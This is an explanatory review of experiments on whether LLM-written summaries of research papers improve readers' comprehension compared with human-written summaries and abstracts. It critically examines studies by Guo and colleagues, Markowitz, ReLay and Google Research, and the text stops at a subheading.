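# Do LLM-Generated Summaries of Research Papers Help Readers Understand Them?

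## Summaries of research papers and what it means to understand one

A summary of a research paper is a short text that gives the paper's question and main findings to someone who has not read the paper and may never read it. Until recently, researchers, journal editors and writers at medical organisations wrote nearly all of these summaries. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of them. Yale School of Medicine posts AI-generated summaries of its researchers' papers, each about 400 words long, after one of the paper's authors has reviewed the text. The publisher Wolters Kluwer (2025) has built AI article summaries into Ovid, its platform for clinicians and researchers. Students and scientists also make their own by giving a paper to a chatbot.

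LLM-generated summaries of research papers usually read well, but it is harder to establish whether they help people understand the research, and experiments have reached opposite conclusions. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave readers without medical training a summary of a biomedical abstract, written either by a person or by GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The two groups rated their texts about equally for ease and organisation, but the group that read the human version got more answers right on identical multiple-choice questions, a difference that the ratings alone would not have revealed.

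### The texts and their readers

The word "summary" covers several kinds of text, written by different people for different readers. The abstract is written by a paper's own authors and appears at the start of the paper. PNAS (2020), the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, allows 250 words for it and asks authors to address "the general reader". In practice, abstracts use a lot of specialist vocabulary. *Making Science Simple* (Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from the biology journal eLife. In the abstract, the researchers "undertook proteome-wide genetic colocalisation tests" to find proteins that may raise the risk of severe COVID-19. The summary for non-specialists begins with the range of symptoms that infected people can have.

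That second version is a plain language summary, a short account of a study for readers without training in its field. The most detailed rules for writing one come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a medical question. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) sets a length of 400 to 850 words and defines the audience as anyone who needs the evidence to make a decision about health care. Writers must open with two or three key messages, leave out statistics such as confidence intervals, explain the limits of the evidence in ordinary words, and avoid recommending a treatment. Pitcher and her co-authors had written more than 160 of these summaries and still needed about five hours to get to know a review and produce a first draft, which helps explain why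 publishers are interested in automating the work.

Several journals from the open-access publisher PLOS ask a paper's authors to write a plain language summary of 150 to 200 words. At eLife, expert editors write a "digest" of about twice that length, using the article and its authors' answers to their questions. Both kinds of summary differ from abstracts in content as well as vocabulary, with more on why the question matters and less on what the researchers measured. Goldsack and colleagues used a trained classifier to label each sentence by its role, and found that background took up 35% of PLOS abstracts and 58% of the matching plain language summaries, while the share for results fell from 35% to 18%.

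A significance statement is shorter still. PNAS prints it with the abstract and asks authors to use at most 120 words and make it understandable to an "undergraduate-educated scientist outside their field". *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) treats these statements as lay summaries and tests them on the general public. But the reader PNAS describes has a science degree, and this difference matters when an LLM's text is compared with a significance statement for readers without one.

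Text simplification rewrites an existing passage in easier words while trying to keep all its content, whereas a summary drops some. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) describes a project in which an LLM simplified short scientific texts for scientists and engineers from other disciplines, and experts then edited the results. The readers' comments show that easier words can be less precise. For example, "NP-hard" names a specific class of very difficult computing problems, and a generic paraphrase is friendlier but no longer identifies that class.

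A chatbot summary often has no editor. The reader supplies the paper, says what they want, and gets a text that nobody else will see. Three of the computer science students in *Relying on LLMs* (2026) asked chatbots for a paper's contributions, methods and results. Nearly all of the six graduate researchers interviewed for *TreeReader* (2025) used LLM tools to make sense of papers, mainly for summaries, though they found the summaries too wordy on topics they already knew. The reader's questions can also shape the summary. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had people ask a chatbot at least three questions about a medical abstract, and the model then wrote a plain language summary based on what each person had asked.

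### How a language model writes a summary

An LLM receives the source text together with an instruction, called a prompt, and produces the summary piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the source, the prompt and everything it has written so far. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the summary ends. Fonseca and Cohen (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, accordingly treat a summary S as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on the document D and the prompt p. Written out token by token, that is

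P(S | D, p) = P(s₁ | D, p) × P(s₂ | D, p, s₁) × P(s₃ | D, p, s₁, s₂) × …

Changing the prompt changes which summaries a model is likely to produce. A prompt can fix the number of sentences, the grammatical person or the keywords to cover. Guo and colleagues told GPT-4 to imagine being a skilled scientific writer and to rewrite an abstract in plain language. They varied the instructions so that some versions aimed at simplicity and others at coherence, informativeness or faithfulness. Markowitz adapted the guidance that PNAS gives authors, including advice to avoid numbers and measurements unless necessary. Such an instruction affects what a reader can learn from the summary, however clearly it is written.

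The choice of source matters as much. In all three experiments described so far, the model was given only the abstract. It could add general background from its training, such as what a protein is, but not a caveat that appeared only in the body of the paper. A full paper provides far more material. The PLOS articles that Goldsack and colleagues collected average about 5,400 words and the eLife articles about 7,800, so a 200-word summary must leave out nearly everything, and the model rather than the authors selects what to include.

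LLMs write fluently because of how developers train them. In the first and longest phase, the model practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of human writing. Grammar, transitions and the usual structure of an explanation recur there so often that the model almost always gets them right. A specific paper's finding may appear only once, in the source that the user has just supplied. Developers then usually train the model further on people's choices between texts, which favours prose that people like. This training doesn't guarantee that a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports every claim in it. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that current models write fluent, coherent summaries but still insert statements with no basis in the document. The usual training procedure also doesn't check what readers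 learn from a summary.

### Fluency, preference, perceived understanding and comprehension

When people call a summary "clear", they may mean that it is fluent, that they prefer it to another text, that they feel they understood it, or that they did understand it. To distinguish these meanings, suppose that 240 adults who sleep badly take part in a trial. Half walk every evening and half read a leaflet about sleep. After eight weeks, the walkers fall asleep twelve minutes sooner than the others but sleep no longer in total. Two summaries of the trial are available.

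> **A.** Evening walks can help adults who struggle to sleep. In a new study, people who walked each evening fell asleep sooner than people who did not.
>
> **B.** In a new study, adults with poor sleep either walked each evening or read a leaflet. The walkers fell asleep twelve minutes sooner but slept no longer in total.

The cheapest way to assess fluency needs no readers. A readability formula computes a score from features such as the length of words and sentences. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling that a text demands:

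grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Summary A has 13 words per sentence and 1.35 syllables per word, which gives a grade of 5.4. Summary B's grade is 6.3, so by this measure A is easier to read by about a school year. *Not too long do read* (2025) applies seven such formulas to one-line summaries of papers. Some count letters instead of syllables, and one, the Dale-Chall score, checks words against a list of 3,000 common ones. A lower number means easier reading on all seven, but a higher number means easier reading on the related Flesch Reading Ease score, which Markowitz uses. Pitcher and her co-authors recommend the formulas only as a rough guide, because a difficult word raises the score even when the summary needs it. A worse limitation is that the score would stay the same if someone shuffled the words of each sentence into nonsense.

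Researchers therefore also ask readers to rate the quality of a summary, usually by scoring some property of the text from 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues asked how well-structured and logically organised the summary was and, as a measure of simplicity, how easy it was to understand. The second question is partly about the reader's own experience. The feeling that a text is easy to read, which psychologists call processing fluency, can influence judgements of other things, such as how trustworthy the author is.

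Experimenters measure preference by having people choose between texts. Fonseca and Cohen had graduate students pick the best and worst of three summaries without knowing which one a person had written. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, readers compared an original with its simplified version and chose the better one for understanding. Their choices show which text they thought would help, but don't test comprehension.

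Perceived understanding is how well readers say they have understood. Markowitz asked readers "How much of this writing did you understand?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who has read summary A could honestly answer 7, since nothing in it is hard to follow. But that answer is about the writing, and the same person may still misunderstand the trial.

Comprehension is what a reader can correctly answer, explain or infer after reading, and only a test can show it. For a study of walking and sleep, an experimenter might ask readers in a multiple-choice question whether the walkers slept longer in total than the other group, about as long, or less. Guo and colleagues set three multiple-choice questions per summary, on the study's motivation, methods and main results. Chan and colleagues let readers tick every option that applied, which makes guessing harder. With four options, a blind guess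 has a one in four chance of being right if exactly one option is correct, and a one in fifteen chance if any combination of one or more could be correct.

In a recall test, the experimenter takes the text away and readers write down what they remember, with no answer options to choose from. The results depend on how the answers are scored. Guo and colleagues measured how much the wording of the answer overlapped with that of the summary, which gives credit to readers who have memorised a phrase without understanding it. Markowitz asked readers for the main idea and findings in their own words and had two LLMs grade the answers for accuracy.

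Now suppose a hundred people read A and another hundred read B. Each group rates its text an average of 4.3 out of 5 for ease. A third group reads both, and 60% prefer A. On the question about total sleep, 35 of A's readers and 85 of B's choose the right answer, because many people who read that walks "can help" assume the walkers slept longer. Each of these invented numbers could be accurate, but a report that gave only one of them would mislead. A contains nothing about total sleep, so the question penalises an omission rather than an unclear sentence. Readers get the wrong idea either way, and a single test score does not show which fault caused it.

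### Three views and the questions between them

Guo and colleagues are the main source for the view that readers understand less from LLM summaries than from human ones. They suspect that good ratings mostly reflect fluent prose, which can hide a failure to convey the science.

Markowitz argues the opposite, that LLM summaries help readers understand more, because experts find it hard to write for outsiders and an LLM can put the same material into simpler language that the public finds easier to follow.

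Others hold that whether a summary helps readers understand a paper depends on the reader, the topic and how the summary was produced. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026), a trial at a hospital in Split, Croatia, falls into this group. It measured comprehension separately from clarity, trust and confidence, and compared the effect across two topics.

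The dispute is partly about how to test the summaries. Comparing an LLM summary with a Cochrane summary, which one of the review's authors or editors wrote for anyone making a health care decision, is a harder test than comparing it with a biologist's 120-word summary for other scientists. Three questions about a study's motive, methods and results measure something different from one question about its overall meaning. The dispute is also about whether readers notice when they have missed something or mistake easy reading for understanding. Even a reader who answers every question about a summary correctly may not know what it left out of the paper, and how much that matters depends on whether they go on to read the original.

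## The case that readers understand less from LLM summaries

Guo and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations of LLM-written plain language summaries relied on readability formulas, automatic scores or the ratings of a few well-educated people, none of which shows whether anyone understood the research. Some of the same researchers had relied on such ratings in *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2022). Twelve graduates without biomedical training generally scored short machine-written background passages above those by experts, but the researchers did not ask them what they had learned. In the 2025 experiment, they asked a larger and more varied group that question.

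### The experiment

The human summaries came from CELLS, which Guo, Qiu and colleagues had built for their earlier project. It pairs nearly 63,000 biomedical abstracts with plain language summaries by the papers' authors or other experts. Guo and colleagues drew 50 pairs at random and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. One prompt asked only for a plain language summary. Four others each added one criterion (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last combined all four. Each GPT-4 summary could be up to 350 tokens long, the length of the longest human summary in the sample. With the human versions, there were 350 summaries in all.

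The readers were 150 US residents, proficient in English, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers excluded anyone who had trained in medicine, shadowed hospital staff or taken graduate-level biology. Readers earned a dollar per text, for up to twenty texts. Each person read only one version, so the human group never saw GPT-4 summaries, and nobody knew who or what had written the texts. The researchers planned for five readers per text, or 1,750 sets of answers, and received 1,346 complete sets.

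Readers first read the summary and said how familiar the topic was. They then answered the three multiple-choice questions with the summary still on the screen, so the questions tested whether they could find and grasp the information, and memory mattered little. Next they rated the text for simplicity and coherence and answered a very easy question meant to catch people who weren't paying attention. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down whatever they could recall. Finally, they saw the summary again beside the original abstract and rated how much of the content it captured, how faithful it was, and whether it added the background they needed.

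The researchers used the same three questions for all seven versions of a summary. GPT-4 had written most of the summaries, and models tend to favour their own text, so the researchers had a different LLM, Meta's Llama 3, write the questions. They then checked the questions by hand.

### Similar ratings, fewer correct answers

None of the six LLM versions scored significantly higher than the human one (that is, by more than chance would easily produce) on any of the five rating scales. The only significant difference was that readers rated the version aimed at informativeness lower than the human text for background. The extra instructions made little difference that readers could notice, and the summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

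All six of the LLM's versions had significantly lower grade levels than the human summaries on three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid. The human summaries scored about the same as the abstracts they were meant to simplify. The LLM's advantage may not hold for other kinds of summary. In *Not too long do read*, one-line summaries by LLMs were harder to read than both the human-written ones and the original abstracts.

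On the multiple-choice questions the order was reversed, and readers of the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. GPT-4's summaries were longer on average, so a lack of space doesn't explain the result. Guo and colleagues show the accuracy for each version in a bar chart without figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their counts of answers by readers' familiarity with the topic imply that about 54% of all answers were correct, or a little over one and a half questions out of three, even though readers could see the text while answering. Either this group of readers found neither kind of summary easy, or many of them weren't trying very hard.

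Someone deciding whether to publish LLM summaries would have reached a different decision with each of the three measures. GPT-4 did better on the formulas, the human writers did better on the questions, and the ratings suggest that who writes the summary makes no difference. Guo and colleagues trust the questions, because the purpose of a plain language summary is to inform people.

### How ratings can predict comprehension and still miss the gap

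There is an apparent contradiction in the results. Ratings failed to separate the human summaries from GPT-4's, yet all five ratings predicted how well readers did on the questions. The prediction comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much one quantity changes with another. In simplified form it is

y = m + βx + r + a + e

Here y is the share of the three questions about a text that a reader got right, m is an overall average, and x is one of the reader's ratings of that text, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). r accounts for some readers being better at these tests, a accounts for some abstracts being harder, and e is whatever remains. β is the change in accuracy that goes with a rating one standard deviation higher.

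Guo and colleagues ran this model separately for each rating, on a smaller set of 459 annotations that had passed stricter quality checks. The coefficients were 0.048 for faithfulness, 0.045 for background, 0.040 for coherence, 0.039 for informativeness and 0.037 for simplicity. All five are statistically significant but small. The largest is equivalent to about five percentage points, or one seventh of a question. The data hardly support a ranking, since the 95% confidence intervals for faithfulness (0.016 to 0.079) and simplicity (0.004 to 0.071) overlap so much that the two coefficients could easily be equal. The researchers nonetheless suggest that anyone with a limited budget should ask about faithfulness, background and coherence first.

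With coefficients this small, ratings can't show much about the difference between two kinds of summary. If human summaries raised accuracy by ten percentage points, then at 0.04 per standard deviation, average ratings would have to differ by two and a half standard deviations to reflect the full gain. Competent summaries of the same abstract are likely to differ by far less.

The design adds a second reason. Because every reader saw only one version and the model accounts for each reader's ability, much of the evidence for β comes from comparing texts that the same person read. Suppose Ann reads two human summaries and Ben reads GPT-4's summaries of the same two abstracts. Both rate the first text 4 and the second 3. Ann answers three questions correctly on the first and two on the second; Ben answers two and one. Each reader's higher rating goes with the better score, but their average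 ratings are identical even though Ann scores one question higher on both texts.

### Ten automatic metrics

Developers can't recruit 150 readers every time they change a model, so they usually compare summaries using automated metrics. Guo and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on ten of these, replacing the rating with each metric. The table gives the coefficients for the strict set and for all complete annotations. An asterisk marks those that were still significant after correcting for multiple tests.

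| Metric | What it computes | Strict set (459) | All (1,346) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval | Whether a program can answer questions about a reference text from the summary | 0.039* | 0.040* |
| Coherence-bag | How well each sentence fits the overall topic | 0.033 | 0.024* |
| Coherence-chn | How well each sentence fits the topic and the sentences before it | 0.032 | 0.034* |
| GPT-PPL | How predictable the wording is to a language model | 0.014 | 0.001 |
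| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to a reference text | 0.011 | 0.028* |
| BLEU | Share of the summary's word sequences found in a reference text | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| LENS | A score learned from people's preferences between simplified texts | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| ROUGE | Share of a reference text's word sequences found in the summary | −0.001 | 0.017* |
| METEOR | Word overlap that also counts synonyms and related forms | −0.010 | 0.016 |
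| SARI | Which words the writer added, deleted and kept | −0.016 | −0.003 |

QAEval is the only metric that predicts comprehension in both sets. It generates questions and answers from a reference text, typically a human-written summary, and checks whether a question-answering program can find the same answers in the summary under test. The experimenters tested people in much the same way. QAEval's coefficient is about the same size as those for the human ratings, so it also only weakly predicts how well any one reader will understand a summary.

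The claim that only QAEval works depends partly on the small size of the strict set. The two coherence metrics have nearly the same coefficients there as in the full data but narrowly miss significance (p = 0.053 against a threshold of 0.05), as expected with a third as many annotations. They probably carry some information about comprehension. ROUGE's small effect in the full data, by contrast, vanishes in the cleaner, strict set. ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR reward wording that resembles a reference text, but a good plain language summary can use quite different words.

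GPT-PPL is instructive because it had looked promising. It is based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and familiar, predictable wording gives a lower value. In *Making Health Knowledge Accessible Through Personalized Language Processing*, Guo (2024) altered summaries step by step to test which metrics would register the changes. Of the existing metrics tested, only GPT-PPL responded when the text became simpler. In the experiment with readers it predicted almost nothing, so a metric can detect simpler wording without indicating whether people understand it. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries*, Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model summarise medical abstracts, and automatic metrics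 didn't always match people's judgements of the summaries.

### Missing background as an explanation

The human summaries may have done better because their writers add explanations that the abstracts leave out. Guo and colleagues say they don't know which features of the human texts produced the advantage, but they argue that lay readers need this kind of added background. One example in CELLS is a study of Zika virus in breast milk. Its abstract opens with clinical reports of viral RNA and conflicting evidence on whether it represents infectious virus. The authors' own plain language summary begins with the recent outbreak in Brazil and how much remains unknown about transmission. It also explains that finding a virus's RNA doesn't mean that an intact virus is present. Without that explanation, a lay reader could understand every sentence and still not see why anyone ran the study.

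Such additions are common. When Guo, Qiu and colleagues had two annotators check 250 background passages from CELLS, 63% contained information absent from the abstract. Of those additions, 76% explained the motivation for the research, 38% defined something and 11% gave an example (some did more than one). For a revised version of their paper, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to summarise in plain language and provide the necessary explanations. Raters found its summaries understandable and accurate, but GPT-4 did poorly at adding relevant outside information.

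The 2025 data fit this account. Background had the second-largest coefficient of the five ratings, and the only significant difference in ratings between a human and an LLM version was also on background. But Guo and colleagues overstate their result when they call it quantitative evidence that added background helps lay readers. Readers rated the background after answering the questions, and those who had followed the text well may have rated everything about it generously. The analysis also modeled each rating separately, so it can't show whether background matters apart from a general good impression.

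The prompts may also have limited GPT-4's summaries. The informativeness instruction warned against adding material that wasn't pertinent to the source, and the coherence instruction recommended keeping the abstract's sentence order, which makes it hard to open with the reason for the study. Of the four criteria, only simplicity asked for helpful background. Researchers could test this directly by adding two or three explanatory sentences to half of the GPT-4 summaries and leaving the rest unchanged. If the gap closed, that would point to a problem with this particular prompt rather than with LLM summaries in general.

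### Weaknesses in the comparison

The most serious uncertainty is which text Llama 3 used to write the questions. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether it was the abstract, the human summary or both. If it was the human summary, every answer was certain to be in the human version but might be missing from the other six, an advantage large enough to reverse a result. One question in three was about the study's motivation, the kind of content that human authors most often add from outside the abstract. If the questions came from the abstract alone, the human texts had no such advantage, and their better results would be much more impressive.

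GPT-4 was also given only the abstract, while most of the human summaries came from people who had done the research and knew the whole paper. Many automatic systems summarized from abstracts alone at the time, so the test was realistic. But it doesn't show how well a model would do with the full paper, or how the authors would have done with only their abstract.

The quality of the human summaries must have varied too, given where CELLS gets its texts. About 40% of the collection is significance statements from PNAS, about half is author summaries from five PLOS journals and only about 8% is Cochrane summaries. Guo and colleagues don't give the breakdown of their sample of 50, but a random sample would have roughly the same proportions. Few of these texts were written with the detailed guidance that Cochrane gives its writers, and PNAS intends its statements for scientists. This could strengthen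 the result, since GPT-4's summaries did worse than those of writers who mostly weren't specialists in plain language. But the source of the human texts can't by itself explain why readers do worse with an LLM, because Markowitz compared LLM summaries with PNAS significance statements alone and got the opposite result.

Another concern is how carefully people read. For their strict set, Guo and colleagues kept only annotations that passed the attention check and had completion times in the middle half, which left 34%. The time rule alone removes about half, so roughly a third of the remainder must have failed the attention check, a question whose correct answer was the most common noun in the text. The time rule is also crude, because it discards the slowest quarter along with the fastest, even though people who took longer tended to answer more questions correctly.

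In about a tenth of the annotations, readers described themselves as experts on the topic, even though the screening was meant to exclude people with medical training. They got about 24% of the questions right, roughly what they would get by guessing among four options. Guo and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this, but careless clicking seems more likely, because even an overconfident reader should beat chance with the text on the screen.

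The main comparison between human and LLM summaries uses all 1,346 annotations, including the careless ones, although the researchers report that the overall patterns were the same in the strict set. If careless readers were spread evenly across the versions, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. But an even spread isn't guaranteed with so few people. If the 150 readers were divided equally, each version had about 21, and each person contributed around a dozen annotations. All six LLM versions were compared with the same group of people who read the human summaries. If that group happened to be unusually able or conscientious, every LLM version would look worse. The regressions account for differences between readers, but the t-tests behind the main result don't.

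The recall test does not show that readers understood less from LLM summaries. The results section reports that readers of some LLM versions recalled slightly more than readers of the human one, and that no difference was significant. The discussion section nevertheless presents recall as evidence that people understood the human summaries better. The results section is more reliable here because it reports the actual tests. In any case, recall was scored by word overlap, which does not directly measure understanding.

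Even so, the multiple-choice finding should make people wary of approving LLM summaries based on good ratings. It is much weaker evidence that LLM summaries are generally harder to understand, because it comes from one old model that was given only the abstract, and the origin of the questions is uncertain.

### A later experiment from the same group

The study's first author, Yue Guo, lists it on a personal website only as a preprint, and Chan and colleagues, including Guo, still cited the preprint in May 2026. Their experiment, ReLay, is the closest thing to a follow-up. They compared their LLM summaries with expert-written ones from Cochrane because the 2025 result suggested that human summaries were the harder standard to beat.

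This time, readers scored higher with the LLM summaries. Fifty lay readers each read three Cochrane summaries and then three that GPT-5.2, a much newer model, had written for them personally after they questioned a chatbot about the abstract. They averaged 9.03 points out of 12 on the Cochrane texts and 9.83 on the personalised ones. With the LLM's texts, 27 readers did better and 13 did worse. The LLM summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398.

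ReLay doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because too much changed between the two experiments. The newer one used a different model, different human texts and different questions, and everyone read the Cochrane summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later summaries. The most important difference is that readers discussed the abstract with a chatbot before the summary appeared, and they had probably learned something by then. Readers who sent more messages didn't gain significantly more, but all fifty had the conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the summary.

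## The case that readers understand more from LLM summaries

Many people who work on science communication would have predicted ReLay's result. The usual argument is that experts write badly for outsiders, and that a model can do better for every paper. An expert who has used a term every day for ten years may no longer notice that it needs explaining.

Even Cochrane's summaries have critics, despite their guidance. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, write that these texts often fail in their purpose, are generally hard to read and don't follow the guidelines consistently. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, find that they often require more reading skill than the general population has. Outside Cochrane,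 authors get much less help. Chan and colleagues cite a review in which only 5.1% of leading health journals gave authors written instructions for plain language summaries. *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* says that many of these summaries come from scientists with no training in writing for the public.

The other half of the argument is that LLMs produce summaries faster. Medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on a plain language summary, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite, and LLM drafts cut the time by over 40%. A model working alone takes seconds. Most papers have no plain language summary, so for most readers the realistic alternative to an LLM summary is the abstract. An LLM summary could therefore help them even if it were worse than a good human one.

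All this assumes that easier wording leads to better understanding, which Guo and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt. GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read than the human ones, but people who read GPT-4's summaries answered fewer questions correctly. Three other experiments found that LLM text improved understanding, though each compared it with something different from the others.

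### GPT-4 against the authors' own statements

Markowitz began by measuring how plain PNAS significance statements really are, using 34,584 papers that had both a statement and an abstract. The measure was an index with three parts:

simplicity = common words + Flesch Reading Ease − analytic style

"Common words" is the share of a text's words that appear in a dictionary of everyday English, and "analytic style" is a score for formal writing with many articles and prepositions. Markowitz put all three measures on the same scale before combining them. The significance statements were simpler than the abstracts, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Common words made up 69.8% of the statements and 67.8% of the abstracts, a difference few readers would notice.

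GPT-4 then wrote new statements from 800 of the abstracts. They were simpler than the authors' own by about 0.6 standard deviations, with 75.5% common words. They were still hard to read, with an average Reading Ease score of 17.6, against 12.9 for the authors' versions, on a scale where plain English scores 60 or more. This is partly because GPT-4 was prompted to write text that a scientist from another field could understand.

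For the comprehension experiment, Markowitz recruited 250 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each read five statements from a set of 20 pairs, with either GPT-4's version or the authors' chosen at random. None of them knew who had written which text. After each text, they answered one multiple-choice question about its overall meaning. Then, on a new page without the text, they described the main idea and findings in their own words.

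Google's Gemini wrote the multiple-choice questions after reading both versions of each statement, and was told to ask only questions that readers could answer from either version. Two other models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, then had to agree on the correct option, and they always did. This procedure removes one of the main doubts about Guo and colleagues' test, in which only the human text may have been guaranteed to contain the answers.

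On these questions, GPT-4's readers did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The statistical model's estimates are 0.61 for GPT-4's versions and 0.40 for the authors', in log-odds, which convert to probabilities with

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A typical reader of a typical text had about a 65% chance of answering correctly after reading GPT-4's version and about a 60% chance after reading the authors' version. The p-value for this difference was 0.112, and the data are compatible with GPT-4's readers doing anywhere from about one percentage point worse to about ten points better.

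The written answers gave a much clearer result. People who read the GPT-4 summaries averaged 0.92 for accuracy, against 0.72 for the others (p < 0.001). Markowitz also added the two measures into a comprehension index, which was significantly higher for the GPT-4 group. Most of that difference comes from the written answers, so the claim that people understood more depends heavily on how those answers were graded.

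GPT-4o and GPT-4 graded the answers without being told which version each reader had seen. Their grades agreed fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But GPT-4 had also written half of the texts. People tend to reuse phrases from something they have just read when they summarise it, so answers based on GPT-4's statements may have sounded more like GPT-4, and a model may grade such answers higher. Markowitz could check this by having people grade a few hundred of the answers. Even if the grades are right, the version explained only about 3% of the variation in them, compared with about 55% for differences between readers and between papers.

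A bigger limitation is that Markowitz chose the 20 pairs, out of 800, in which GPT-4's statement used common words more than its counterpart by the widest margin. That is a sensible way to test whether simple wording helps, but it doesn't show how readers would respond to an ordinary pair. The effect would probably be smaller, since it was already smaller with these 20 pairs than in an earlier experiment with only the five most extreme. Readers' perceived understanding was 0.96 points higher for GPT-4's versions on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.48 in the earlier experiment.

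Picking pairs this way may also have favored unusually dense human-written statements. In that case, the results reflect the worst human writing as much as GPT-4's abilities. Markowitz's own conclusion allows for this, since he says in MSUToday's *How AI can help people understand research and trust in science* (2024) that scientists could get the same benefits by cutting jargon and writing more clearly, "no AI necessary".

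### Google's test of simplified passages

The largest experiment avoids both the extreme pairs and the LLM graders. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) describes how Google Research tested Gemini's rewrites of 31 difficult passages on 4,563 people. The rewrites simplify the passages rather than summarize them, and Ardila and Kakarmath also distinguish them from explanations, which often add information. The experiment compared the rewrites with the original passages, so it can show whether an LLM makes expert writing easier to understand, but not whether it does so better than a human writer would.

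The researchers did not write the final prompt by hand. They set up a loop in which several Gemini models improved it:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model, simplifies a set of passages using the current prompt.
2. A second model scores each result for readability from 1 to 10. The researchers had adjusted this scorer to fit human judgements, and it matched them better than the Flesch-Kincaid formula did.
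3. Gemini 1.5 Pro compares the claims in the original with those in the simplified version. It records anything lost, added or distorted and gives serious errors more weight.
4. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro looks at the scores and errors and proposes a better prompt.

The loop ran 824 times, until the scores stopped improving. It balanced readability against faithfulness, because a prompt that made the text easier by leaving out the hard parts would lose points at the third step. No human reader took part in the loop, so the experiment separately tested whether its text helped people.

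The researchers first screened out people with expertise in the subject they would read about. They then randomly assigned the rest to read the original passages, the simplified ones or both together. Half of the groups were "open-book", meaning that people could look at the text while answering, and half were "closed-book". Each passage had two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The researchers wrote the questions using only the original passage, so if Gemini had dropped a fact needed for a question, people who read only the simplified version would have been at a disadvantage.

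Readers of the simplified passages got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. When participants had to answer without the text, accuracy fell by up to nine points in both groups, but the advantage stayed at about four points, so the simplified text did more than make answers easier to look up. Both scores are low, given that guessing would yield 20%. The researchers acknowledge that participants were taking a paid survey and had no particular reason to want to understand the material.

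The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Passages | Questions | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 5 | 10 | 14.6 |
| Personal finance and economics | 7 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science news | 4 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Legal documents | 5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| General biology | 4 | 8 | No significant gain reported |
| Literature and philosophy | 6 | 12 | No significant gain reported |

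The biomedical articles are the only research papers in the set, and they contributed more than half of the overall gain. The average gain for the other five subjects, weighted by number of answers, is only about two points. The same calculation implies that accuracy for biology and literature together fell slightly. One of the biology passages comes from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which has long sentences but few words that an educated reader wouldn't know. Simplification may help most when vocabulary is the main obstacle, as it usually is in a medical paper.

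#### The lung disease passage

The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a passage on combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema, a disease in which two kinds of lung damage occur together. Readers had to choose what happens to the lungs of people with the disease. The correct answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. The wrong answers were also things that can happen to lungs, such as filling with fluid or producing too much mucus.

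The original passage gives the answer as "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma, diffuse interstitial fibrosis". A reader who doesn't know that parenchyma is the working tissue of an organ and that fibrosis is scarring can follow the grammar but still has to guess the meaning. Gemini's version describes damage to the lung tissue from emphysema, which it defines as a disease of the air sacs, and "widespread scarring of the lung tissue, called fibrosis". It also uses shorter sentences. The original has 90 words in four sentences, and the simplified version has 115 words in seven.

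The simplified passage is longer, and most of the extra words are definitions. Gemini has in effect explained the text as well as simplified it, despite the distinction that Ardila and Kakarmath draw between the two. The question also favors readers of Gemini's version, because its correct answer uses the word "scarring", which appears in that version but not in the original. A reader who learns that fibrosis means scarring does understand the disease better. But that gain comes from having a term explained, and a summary also has to choose which findings to keep.

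Gemini's version is not entirely faithful either. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, which can happen without more people having it. Gemini says it is "becoming more common". In another biomedical passage, on cancer treatments, the original gives a response rate of 9% for solid tumours. Gemini overgeneralises by giving 9% as the success rate of the therapy "overall". None of the questions on these passages covered either change, so readers could believe both errors and still get full marks.

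#### Five articles and ten questions

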